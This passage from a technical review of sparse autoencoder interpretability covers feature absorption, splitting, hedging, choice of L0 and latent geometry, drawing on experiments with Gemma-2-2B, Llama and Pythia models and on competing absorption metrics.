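To look for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, the team needed a parent concept they could label in every case, so they chose the first letter of a word. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. The team trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, holding back 20% of the words for testing. They then searched each Gemma Scope SAE for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

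They scored probes and latents by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On average, no SAE's latents scored as high as the probes. Latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be precise but to miss many words, while latents in less sparse ones caught more words and made more false detections.

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 was 0.81, the score a latent with perfect precision would get if it missed about a third of the cases. One word it missed was "short". The probe classified the word correctly and the model could give its first letter, so the information was there. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead.

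Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Two ablations tested whether that contribution mattered to the model. The team measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25, and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this measure by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A latent for "short" could still help with spelling for reasons unrelated to the S direction. When the team removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe and ablated only the rest, the large effect disappeared.

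This is strong evidence, but only for one word. The model was using the S direction to answer, and for "short" the SAE had put that direction into a latent that most people would label just "short". Someone tracing how the model knows the first letter would look at latent 6510 and find it inactive. Chanin and colleagues worry that latents people might use to monitor for bias or deceptive behaviour could fail to activate in the same way.

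They also tried to make the model give a wrong letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this changed the answers substantially on average, but the answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would explain the unchanged answers, since switching off a latent that is already silent does nothing, but the team didn't check whether those words were the absorbed ones.

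### Telling a split from a gap

Some letters had more than one latent for a harmless reason. In an SAE from layer 0, latent 7112 fired on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens beginning with a capital "L". Together they covered the letter, and someone who read their labels would know what each left out. Whether one L latent or two is better depends on what the researcher wants to study.

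Chanin and colleagues detect splits like this by training a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count a latent as part of a split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent made much difference. They report that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 separates the two patterns well.

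The threshold also separates splitting from absorption, partly by size. Suppose a latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.70. A second latent that covered another 5% of the cases would raise F1 from 0.82 to 0.86, and the procedure would count it as a split. The "short" latent covers only one of the many words that start with S, so it barely changes the score and the procedure treats the word as an exception. In both cases a specific latent has taken over some of the cases that a general one would otherwise cover. The two still differ for someone reading the labels, because "capital L" describes a division that people recognise, while "starts with S" gives no indication that "short" will be missing.

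The absorption rate starts from the latents that this procedure has identified for a letter, which the team calls the main latents:

1. Find words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's score for the correct letter. For speed, the team approximated this from gradients.
3. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
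4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The team chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. It considers anything from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for the top latent's lead, and describes the similarity threshold mainly as a way to save compute by skipping latents that are plainly unrelated to the letter. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. The similarity threshold is therefore a very weak filter, and the test depends almost entirely on the ablation.

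### Where absorption appeared

Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern by layer. The trend with sparsity matches the toy model. Width probably matters because a wider SAE has room for more latents for single words, and each of these can absorb the first-letter feature, leaving the general first-letter latent silent on that word. A researcher who widens an SAE to get more specific latents may therefore make its general latents less reliable.

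In a 2026 blog post with public code, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák found the same trend with sparsity in Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 latents at layer 12. The absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. A last-letter task gave a curve of the same shape. His first-letter rates were about a third of those published for another set of JumpReLU SAEs, which he attributes to Gemma Scope's better training. If so, two SAEs with the same width and L0 can differ substantially in absorption.

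Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Most were Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. They also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. The comparison across architectures is limited, but together with the toy results it suggests that absorption isn't caused by one particular way of enforcing sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, show the least absorption in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* results.

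### Whether the metric counts too few or too many

Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rate is probably too low. It counts only cases where the main latents are completely off, so it misses partial absorption, and where one latent dominates, so it misses cases where two latents share the parent's direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about that point the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the activations at the word no longer affects the answer.

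They suggested replacing the ablation with a direct measure of how much of the probe direction each latent supplies:

$$\frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d_p}{a \cdot d_p} > \tau_c$$

Here a is the activation vector, d_p is the probe's direction, and â_l is what latent l adds to the reconstruction. A latent absorbs the concept if its share exceeds the threshold τ_c. *SAEBench (2025)*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, based its absorption metric on this idea after manual inspection found cases that the original metric missed. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models (2025)* notes that the change allows more consistent comparisons across layers.

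*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* applies the projection measure to families of concepts as well as to first letters, and reports two scores. Full absorption requires every main latent to be essentially off and another latent to supply at least 40% of the projection. Fractional absorption measures how much other latents supply when the main ones fall short. Suppose the activation on some S word has a projection of 10 on the S probe. If the S latent is off and a word latent supplies 5, the case counts as full absorption. If the S latent supplies 3 and the word latent 5, it counts only toward the fractional score. *Feature Hedging (2025)* also reports a fractional score, to detect parents that fire more weakly than they should.

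Without the ablation, however, the metric no longer tests whether the model uses the part of the probe direction that a latent supplies. A latent that fires strongly for some other reason can supply part of that direction through interference.

Dvořák tested for this by running both metrics on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. The projection metric flagged 12% of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3% when he replaced the probe with a random direction. The ablation metric flagged none of 727 candidates in Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 in Gemma-2-9B. He concludes that the projection metric over-reports on this property.

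Some of the simpler explanations don't fit the results. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so it could do the task. The ablation metric detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5%. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, until accuracy fell to about 90%, the metric still detected absorption in roughly 2% to 3% of cases. At those rates, about five to ten of the 273 capitalisation candidates should have shown absorption.

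The projection result is the weaker half of the comparison because its 95% interval (7.7% to 19.1%) slightly overlaps the one for random directions (1.4% to 8.1%). Capitalisation was also the only non-spelling property with enough tokens for a useful test, and all the SAEs came from Gemma Scope. Dvořák acknowledges these limits.

A score of zero on the ablation metric may also understate how much absorption there is. Capitalisation is common and correlated with many other things, and Dvořák suspects that the SAE spreads it over several latents, as happens in feature hedging. If so, no single latent will have a clearly larger effect than the others, and the metric will register no absorption. This is one of the ways Chanin and colleagues expected it to undercount. The score also depends on how well the prompt elicits the skill. When Dvořák kept the same SAE but varied the spelling prompt so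 that accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection metric stayed near 60%.

The two metrics may measure different things. The projection metric locates a direction that a probe can read among the SAE's latents, while the ablation metric identifies which latent the model depends on for an answer. The two agreed for "short". For capitalisation, the model may not use the probe's direction to answer at all. If so, the projection metric could describe the SAE's contents correctly but still be misleading about the model's behaviour.

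A larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), hasn't settled this. It audited six of the metrics in SAEBench and found that two shouldn't be used to evaluate SAEs, partly because training an SAE for longer could lower its score. It left out the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality. For now, the evidence that absorption exists and rises with sparsity is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

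Both metrics also require naming the concept and training a probe for it first. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, an informal post, proposes searching without labels for pairs of latents that don't fire together but have similar effects, as measured by the latents of a second SAE. The post notes that the search fails if the second SAE has the same absorption as the first.

### Why nested latents are unstable

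The toy model shows that one SAE absorbed one child. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result about which sets of latents can be optimal. At an optimum, no small change to the latents lowers the loss. Dorrell uses this requirement to derive a condition relating the angle between two latents' directions to when they fire.

For two latents, the condition can be checked by hand. Let z₂ be the activation of the second latent and m its average over all inputs, and rescale it as

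$$r = \frac{z_2 - m}{m}$$

so that r is −1 whenever the latent is off. Now take only the inputs on which the first latent is off, and note the lowest and highest values of r among them. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, −cos θ has to lie in that range.

In the toy model the child's average activation is 0.05, so r is −1 when the child is absent and 19 when it is present. If the two features are independent, the child sometimes appears without the parent. The range of r when the parent is absent then runs from −1 to 19, which allows any angle θ between the latents. If the features are nested, the child is always absent when the parent is, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. That requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents have the same direction. The true features are perpendicular, so a pair of latents that matches them can't be optimal.

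Absorption fixes this by making the latents mutually exclusive. Once the parent's latent fires only when the child is absent, the child's latent now fires on some inputs where the parent's is off, and the range again runs from −1 to 19. The cosine between the two directions is now 0.71, and −0.71 is well within that range.

Splitting leads to the same kind of result. If an SAE replaces "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, the breeds are mutually exclusive. If it has latents for only some breeds, it can keep a "dog" latent that fires on the rest. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting in which one category is "none of the others". This fits the borderline cases in the splitting measure, where the size of a latent's share decided which name it got.

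He tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the text the SAE was trained on. The test is lenient, since one strong firing of the child without the parent can be enough to pass it, but the same SAE did produce violations on French, German and code. It produced more when he applied it to layers further from layer 8.

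On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it fired whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" did. On English text, the two were not nested. Latents that are separate on one body of text can therefore be nested on another, so which general latents survive depends partly on the training text.

Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the imperfectly nested toy example shows. The child sometimes appeared alone in that example, so a faithful coding would have met the condition, but the SAE still absorbed part of the parent. Dorrell also studies an idealised version of the problem with an L1 penalty and no encoder, in which every input gets the best possible set of activations. A real SAE computes its activations with a simple encoder and may not reach that optimum.

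Under the same idealisation, splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's fixed offset, has its own latent. With enough width, the best SAE would reach this limit, because the L1 penalty favours a single compound latent for any input that would otherwise activate two. A stronger penalty lowers the number of latents required, because inputs close to the offset then need none.

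Given these results, finding latents for "short" and for most other S words, but none that covers all S words, is weak evidence that the model has no general feature for the first letter. The SAE would give the same result if the model had that feature.

### A boundary for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out to calculate the penalty at which absorption becomes worthwhile, but it uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a family of specific concepts collapses into one general latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) also describes the specific concept as merging into the general latent, although it measures absorption with the first-letter test, which detects the reverse.

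In the HiPACE model, each child consists of a shared parent direction v plus a direction of its own with strength α. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. If k children are active at once, say apple, banana and pear, the activation vector contains k copies of v and k individual parts. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

- With a latent for each child, it makes no error and pays λ for each active latent, a total of λk.
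- With a single latent for the parent, it pays λ once but loses the individual parts, which adds a squared error of α²k.

Setting λk equal to λ + α²k gives the penalty at which the costs match:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at a penalty of 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. With a penalty of 0.3, the loss is lower with the child latents (0.9) than with the parent latent (1.05). With a penalty of 0.5, the loss is lower with the parent (1.25) than with the children (1.5).

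The formula has no finite value for k = 1, because one child latent incurs no more sparsity penalty than one parent latent and makes no error. In the first-letter experiment, each token is a single word, so k = 1 and the boundary does not apply to the "short" case. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, absorption lowered the loss at any sparsity penalty above zero, whereas here the parent latent gives a lower loss only when the penalty is above a threshold.

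Zhang and colleagues recognise that their notion differs from the older one and include a table separating three meanings of the term. The table describes the older notion as a child latent skipping some of its cases, and links this to the L1 penalty. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the parent's latent skipped cases instead, and the effect also appeared in SAEs without an L1 penalty.

The boundary follows directly from the two costs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real SAEs behave accordingly, using public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small research model, and families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. Their first test, which they had registered in advance, required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced the failure to an effect of family size and developed a new measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match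 a family's parent with how closely they match its children.

With the new measure fixed, they tested families they hadn't used to develop it and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. Randomly assembled families didn't show these correlations. This is reasonable evidence that the SAE's directions reflect real families of concepts, though they had chosen a different version of the measure for each layer. It is weaker evidence for the boundary, because a TopK SAE has no penalty λ to compare with λ_c and the prediction used the size of each family instead of the number of children active at once.

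## Too few latents or the wrong sparsity level: mixed directions

Absorption needs a latent for each of two features. If an SAE has a latent for only one, training tends to mix part of the other feature into it, so its direction points between the two. In *Feature Hedging*, David Chanin and two co-authors describe this as reconstructing both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. A similar mixture appears when an SAE has enough latents but its L0, the average number active per input, is too low. Some values of L0 are therefore wrong, at least in synthetic data.

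### Why the reconstruction error favours a mixture

Suppose A and B are features with perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, and each has strength 1 when present. B appears only alongside A, on 20% of A's inputs. The SAE has a single latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever A is present and adds a + cb to the reconstruction. On 80% of those inputs B is absent, and the extra cb is an error. On the other 20% the reconstruction falls short by 1 − c. The average squared error is

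$$E(c) = 0.8\,c^2 + 0.2\,(1-c)^2$$

This is 0.20 when c = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.16 at c = 0.2. The best contribution, a + 0.2b, is the average of the activation vectors on which the latent fires. It points 11 degrees away from a, even though the latent fires on exactly the right inputs.

The sparsity term doesn't favor this mixture. The latent fires on the same inputs as before, so the number of active latents doesn't change. With an L1 penalty and a decoder direction of length 1, the activation must rise from 1 to 1.02 to produce the longer vector, so the penalty slightly discourages the mixture.

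If the encoder can also pick up B, the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. Ignoring the SAE's fixed offset, the error then falls to about 0.153 when the latent mixes 0.24 parts of B with one part of A. The trained SAE in *Feature Hedging* learned a similar mix, with B's share about a quarter of A's in both the encoder and the decoder. Absorption, by contrast, changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

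The offset matters once B can appear without A. It can supply B's average strength on inputs where the latent is off, which leaves the latent to correct for the difference when A is present. For a latent that fires at strength 1 exactly when A is present, the best amount of B is

$$c = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

where the two terms are the shares of inputs containing B among those with and without A. The formula gives the right sign for the team's four toy experiments:

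| B when A is present | B when A is absent | Predicted c | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | A pure latent, with B in the offset at strength 0.2 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Some B in the latent |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some B with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount of B in the latent |

The strong penalty prevented mixing in the third case because an encoder that picks up B also fires when B appears alone. It didn't help in the second case, where B never appears alone, or in the fourth, where a negative amount of B adds no extra firings. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in the two correlated cases without nesting.

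Hedging therefore requires only correlated features and too few latents to represent them separately. Most concepts in text are correlated with many others, and even very wide SAEs seem to miss features, so the team expects hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on language models.

### Looking for hedging in Gemma

A language model's true features are unknown, so the team tested for mixing indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. The team took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training two versions of each, one with 64 added latents and one without, for the same number of tokens. They then measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

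At layer 12, this measure fell as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. This trend fits the toy model well. The nonzero value at the largest width is less conclusive, because random directions are a lenient baseline. Activation vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and ordinary drift in training may follow the directions with more variation even if the old latents contained nothing extra.

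In a smaller test, the team added one latent to an SAE of width 8,192. The new latent fired on references to CSS, the style sheets of web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used when linking to style sheets and other files. The toy model predicts hedging in pairs like this.

*HiPACE* reports little hedging in Pythia-160m, but its test would probably have missed hedging. The test takes the most typical latent for each of 50 noun families and measures the mismatch between that latent's encoder row and decoder direction. The median mismatch was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder together, so a latent with 0.24 parts of B in both would score 0.

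### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can also have too few active latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example in which feature A is present on 80% of inputs and feature B on half of those. The SAE has a latent for each feature but can activate only one per input. If each latent represents a single feature, the SAE fails to reconstruct B whenever both appear, for an average squared error of 0.4. If A's latent instead mixes A and B in the ratio 3 to 2, the error falls to 0.154.

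They prove that such a shift lowers the error for any number of features, provided some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE can use per input. The proof leaves out the offset, and it implies mixing even between independent features. Their trained toy SAEs do have an offset. In these, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign, which is what the formula above would suggest.

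Their main toy model has 50 correlated features, of which 11 are present on an average input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

- At 11, the SAE recovered the true features.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features suffered most.
- At 18, many latents were correct and others were mixtures.

The SAE trained at an L0 of 5, meaning an average of five active latents, had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE architectures by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Below the true L0, the correct SAE would look worse on such a plot than an incorrect one.

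Too low an L0 was also harder to correct during training than too high an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE still recovered the features when they started with an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, but many latents remained wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11.

### Estimating the right L0

In a language model nobody knows the number of active features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents have each taken in a little of the same feature, their directions should resemble each other. Two latents that each have a similarity of 0.2 with a shared extra feature, for example, have a similarity of 0.04 with each other when their main features are perpendicular. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

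$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here h is the width and d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained SAEs of width 32,768 at a range of L0 values on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity measure rose sharply at low L0 in both models. Just above that range, at an L0 of around 200, small sets of latents also did best at predicting labels in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. This agreement is useful evidence because the similarity was computed without the labels.

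Choosing a value from the curve still takes judgement. In Llama the curve had a clear minimum, but at layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range, and the best predictions matched the bend before the curve rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding an exact optimum.

An SAE may not have a single L0 that is best for all its latents. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma, some latents appeared to have become purer while others had become more mixed. A BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all its latents after training, which may be too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, whose thresholds differ between latents, performed better at high L0.

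Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is roughly 200 to 250. Most of the openly released SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs, have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. But those SAEs were trained on various models and layers, and we can't tell from an estimate for one layer of Gemma whether each of them is too sparse. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together had an L0 of about 35 to 44, but the right value for GPT-2 could well be lower than for Gemma.

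If the conclusion holds, it affects editing a model as well as reading it. Adding a mixed latent's direction to the activations also adds parts of unintended features, possibly in combinations that never occur in ordinary text. If the mixing is negative, the edit would add the reverse of a feature's direction, which may not correspond to any concept.

### The right L0 depends on the width

The right L0 changes when the SAE is too narrow for all the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active per input, and the latents were purest near that L0 rather than 11. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

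In a larger synthetic test, no L0 solved the problem. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features with correlations and nesting, 34 of them active on average. They trained SAEs of width 4,096 at L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The features in this data are linear by construction, so unusual geometry in the model can't explain the gap.

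Chanin is the lead author of all these studies, so evidence from other groups is especially valuable. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a separate synthetic experiment with 128 features. The share of features that TopK SAEs recovered fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50, which supports the claim that L0 can be too high. They caution that the experiment shows sensitivity to k when the true features are known and doesn't rank methods for language models.

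### An objection from shared latents

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about narrow SAEs. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed features. They then prove that a dictionary with too few latents approximately recovers the most common features if its sparsity is right and each feature sometimes appears without each of the others. They also extend the result to nested features. Widening the dictionary should therefore add rarer features while keeping the common ones.

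They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. So many matches would be surprising if hedging had badly distorted most latents in the smaller SAEs.

The two accounts are compatible if the distortion is usually small. In the worked example, a + 0.2b has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a, so it approximately recovers A. The distortion can be much larger when many features are missing. With 50 missing features like B, each perpendicular to the others and present on 20% of A's inputs, the similarity falls to 0.58. With a thousand that are each present on 1% of those inputs, it falls only to 0.95. Narrow SAEs should therefore do reasonably well if the features they miss are mostly rare, and badly if they miss many features that often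 occur with the ones they keep.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, so neither narrow nor wide SAEs give a neutral view of the model. Matryoshka SAEs have both problems because their inner dictionaries are narrow. *Feature Hedging* reports that absorption and hedging push a parent's encoder in opposite directions, and that giving the inner dictionaries less weight can make the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model, they cancelled almost perfectly when the child features were equally common, but no single weight worked for all the child features when their frequencies differed.

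Peng and colleagues' results suggest that absorption at large widths may be partly a problem of sparsity. For prefixes, geography and species, their SAEs recovered both general and specific features best at one of the two largest widths. In some cases a general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew and then easier again. This fits the earlier BatchTopK toy model, where absorption appeared when the budget was slightly below the number of active features. It is still unknown whether general features also return in SAEs trained on a language model's token-by-token activations.

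L0 should therefore be calibrated, at least where the features are known. In a language model, the best available check is to train SAEs at several L0 values and look for the sharp rise in decoder similarity, alongside tests on labelled concepts. For the Gemma and Llama layers studied, these checks give good reason to distrust an L0 of 20 at width 32,768. They don't establish that the model has 200 active features per token, because that estimate depends on the width and assumes that the features are linear.

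## The geometry each architecture assumes

Even at a well-chosen width and L0, an SAE can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations have a shape that the encoder can pick out. The choice of architecture is therefore a guess about how concepts are arranged in the model's activation space.

### The shapes an encoder can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes each latent by its receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires. L1 SAEs usually use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires when a single weighted sum passes a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest values fire, and their receptive fields are wedges that widen with distance from the origin. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in direction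 rather than strength. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, which works best if all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU latent that fires on warm must also fire on cold or hot, because warm lies between them. TopK without offsets selects the same latents for all three, because scaling an activation vector scales every latent's value by the same factor. An encoder that measured distance could have a latent that fires only near 2. But it's debatable whether "warm" needs its own latent, because one latent whose activation rises from 1 to 3 already represents the temperature.

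Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on synthetic data in which each cluster of points represented a concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin from the others, but not a cluster near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did only moderately well on both.

In a second experiment, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so at a modest k it missed much of the larger clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for those clusters and represented nearly all of them well. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, might avoid this problem, but it wasn't tested.

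The team also built an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The latents with prototypes nearest the input fire, and their activations add up to 1. SpaDE scored an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had latents that perfectly identified parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower.

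These experiments show that architectures with similar aims can find different concepts, but the concepts tested were mutually exclusive. No word in the artificial language, for instance, was both a noun and a verb. A language model's activation vector is thought to be a sum of many features, and a distance-based encoder may do less well when several are present. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the encoder to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

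### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that differed mainly in one variable, such as the day or the temperature. The activations for days of the week formed a cycle, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This experiment didn't use an SAE, so its evidence for the cycle doesn't depend on an SAE's settings.

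A circle needs two dimensions. Because latents can't have negative activations, an SAE needs four of them to cover it with perpendicular axes, pointing right, left, up and down. But an L1 penalty favours using more. If N latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and each point is rebuilt exactly from its two neighbouring latents, the average sum of the activations is

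$$\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N}$$

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Neighbouring latents become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 at eight latents and 0.97 at 24. The number of latents grows with width, although there is still only one feature. If seven of them are labelled Monday to Sunday, they look like seven separate concepts, and the list does not show that the days form a cycle.

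In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface). The loss kept falling as the SAE covered the circle with dozens of latents, each firing on a short arc.

Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. They contrast it with capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents fires across the whole shape and their combined activations give the position on it. In synthetic mixtures of known shapes, capture was best when the SAE had about four active latents per input. With fewer, the SAE split shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired at each point. SAEs for language models tended to mix capture and tiling.

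Researchers can sometimes recover the shape afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the known shapes from their synthetic data by searching for sets of latents whose firings were strongly correlated or anti-correlated. Similar decoder directions alone weren't always enough to find a set. Latents can also tile a circle in many equally good ways, which might explain some of the differences between autoencoders trained with different random seeds.

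### How much width a curved feature can use up

If an SAE keeps adding latents to common curved features, it may never reach the rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss slowly, without reaching a plateau. When β is smaller than α, the number of features D that an SAE of width N discovers grows as

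$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Those values of α and β are plausible but uncertain. The team measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions. The firing frequencies of latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but only if each latent matches one feature, which absorption and tiling would both prevent.

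The main reason to doubt the pessimistic result is that real features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, even with JumpReLU. This is probably because a receptive field with a flat boundary can't cover the same narrow arc at every strength. On a circle of radius 1, a latent that fires within 15 degrees of its direction needs a threshold of about 0.97. At radius 2, the same threshold lets it fire within 61 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. TopK's wedge-shaped receptive fields could cover the same arc at every strength, so TopK SAEs might still tile such features.

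Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope and found few latents with near-duplicate directions. In one SAE they examined closely, whenever a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour was dead, so the pair wasn't dividing up a shape. They leave open whether real SAEs waste their width on tiling.

### Replacing directions with subspaces

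*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, a June 2026 paper by Dalili and Mahdavi, proves two results about why standard SAEs split multi-dimensional features. One concerns the number of directions needed. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and strength t, the SAE can use only k directions for it at once, and the reconstruction error must not exceed ε. If k is less than d, the number of directions N satisfies

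$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one direction active at a time, halving the error requires about twice as many directions. For a four-dimensional feature, it requires about eight times as many with k = 1 and twice as many with k = 2. Once k reaches d, a fixed set of d directions is enough.

The proof requires the feature's values to fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius t. Seven isolated points wouldn't meet this condition, and seven latents could reconstruct them perfectly. So whether the result applies to weekdays depends on how much the activations for "Tuesday" vary around their average in the relevant directions.

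The other result is that, with an L1 penalty, adding almost any other direction within a feature's subspace lowers the loss, even if the SAE already has a set of perpendicular directions spanning that subspace. This is similar to the blue squares example, where using one diagonal latent instead of two reduced the penalty. The proof assumes that the feature's values are spread evenly over a whole sphere, that the penalty is small, and that every input gets the best possible activations. A real encoder may not be able to compute those activations, as the example with varying strength shows. The result also doesn't cover TopK.

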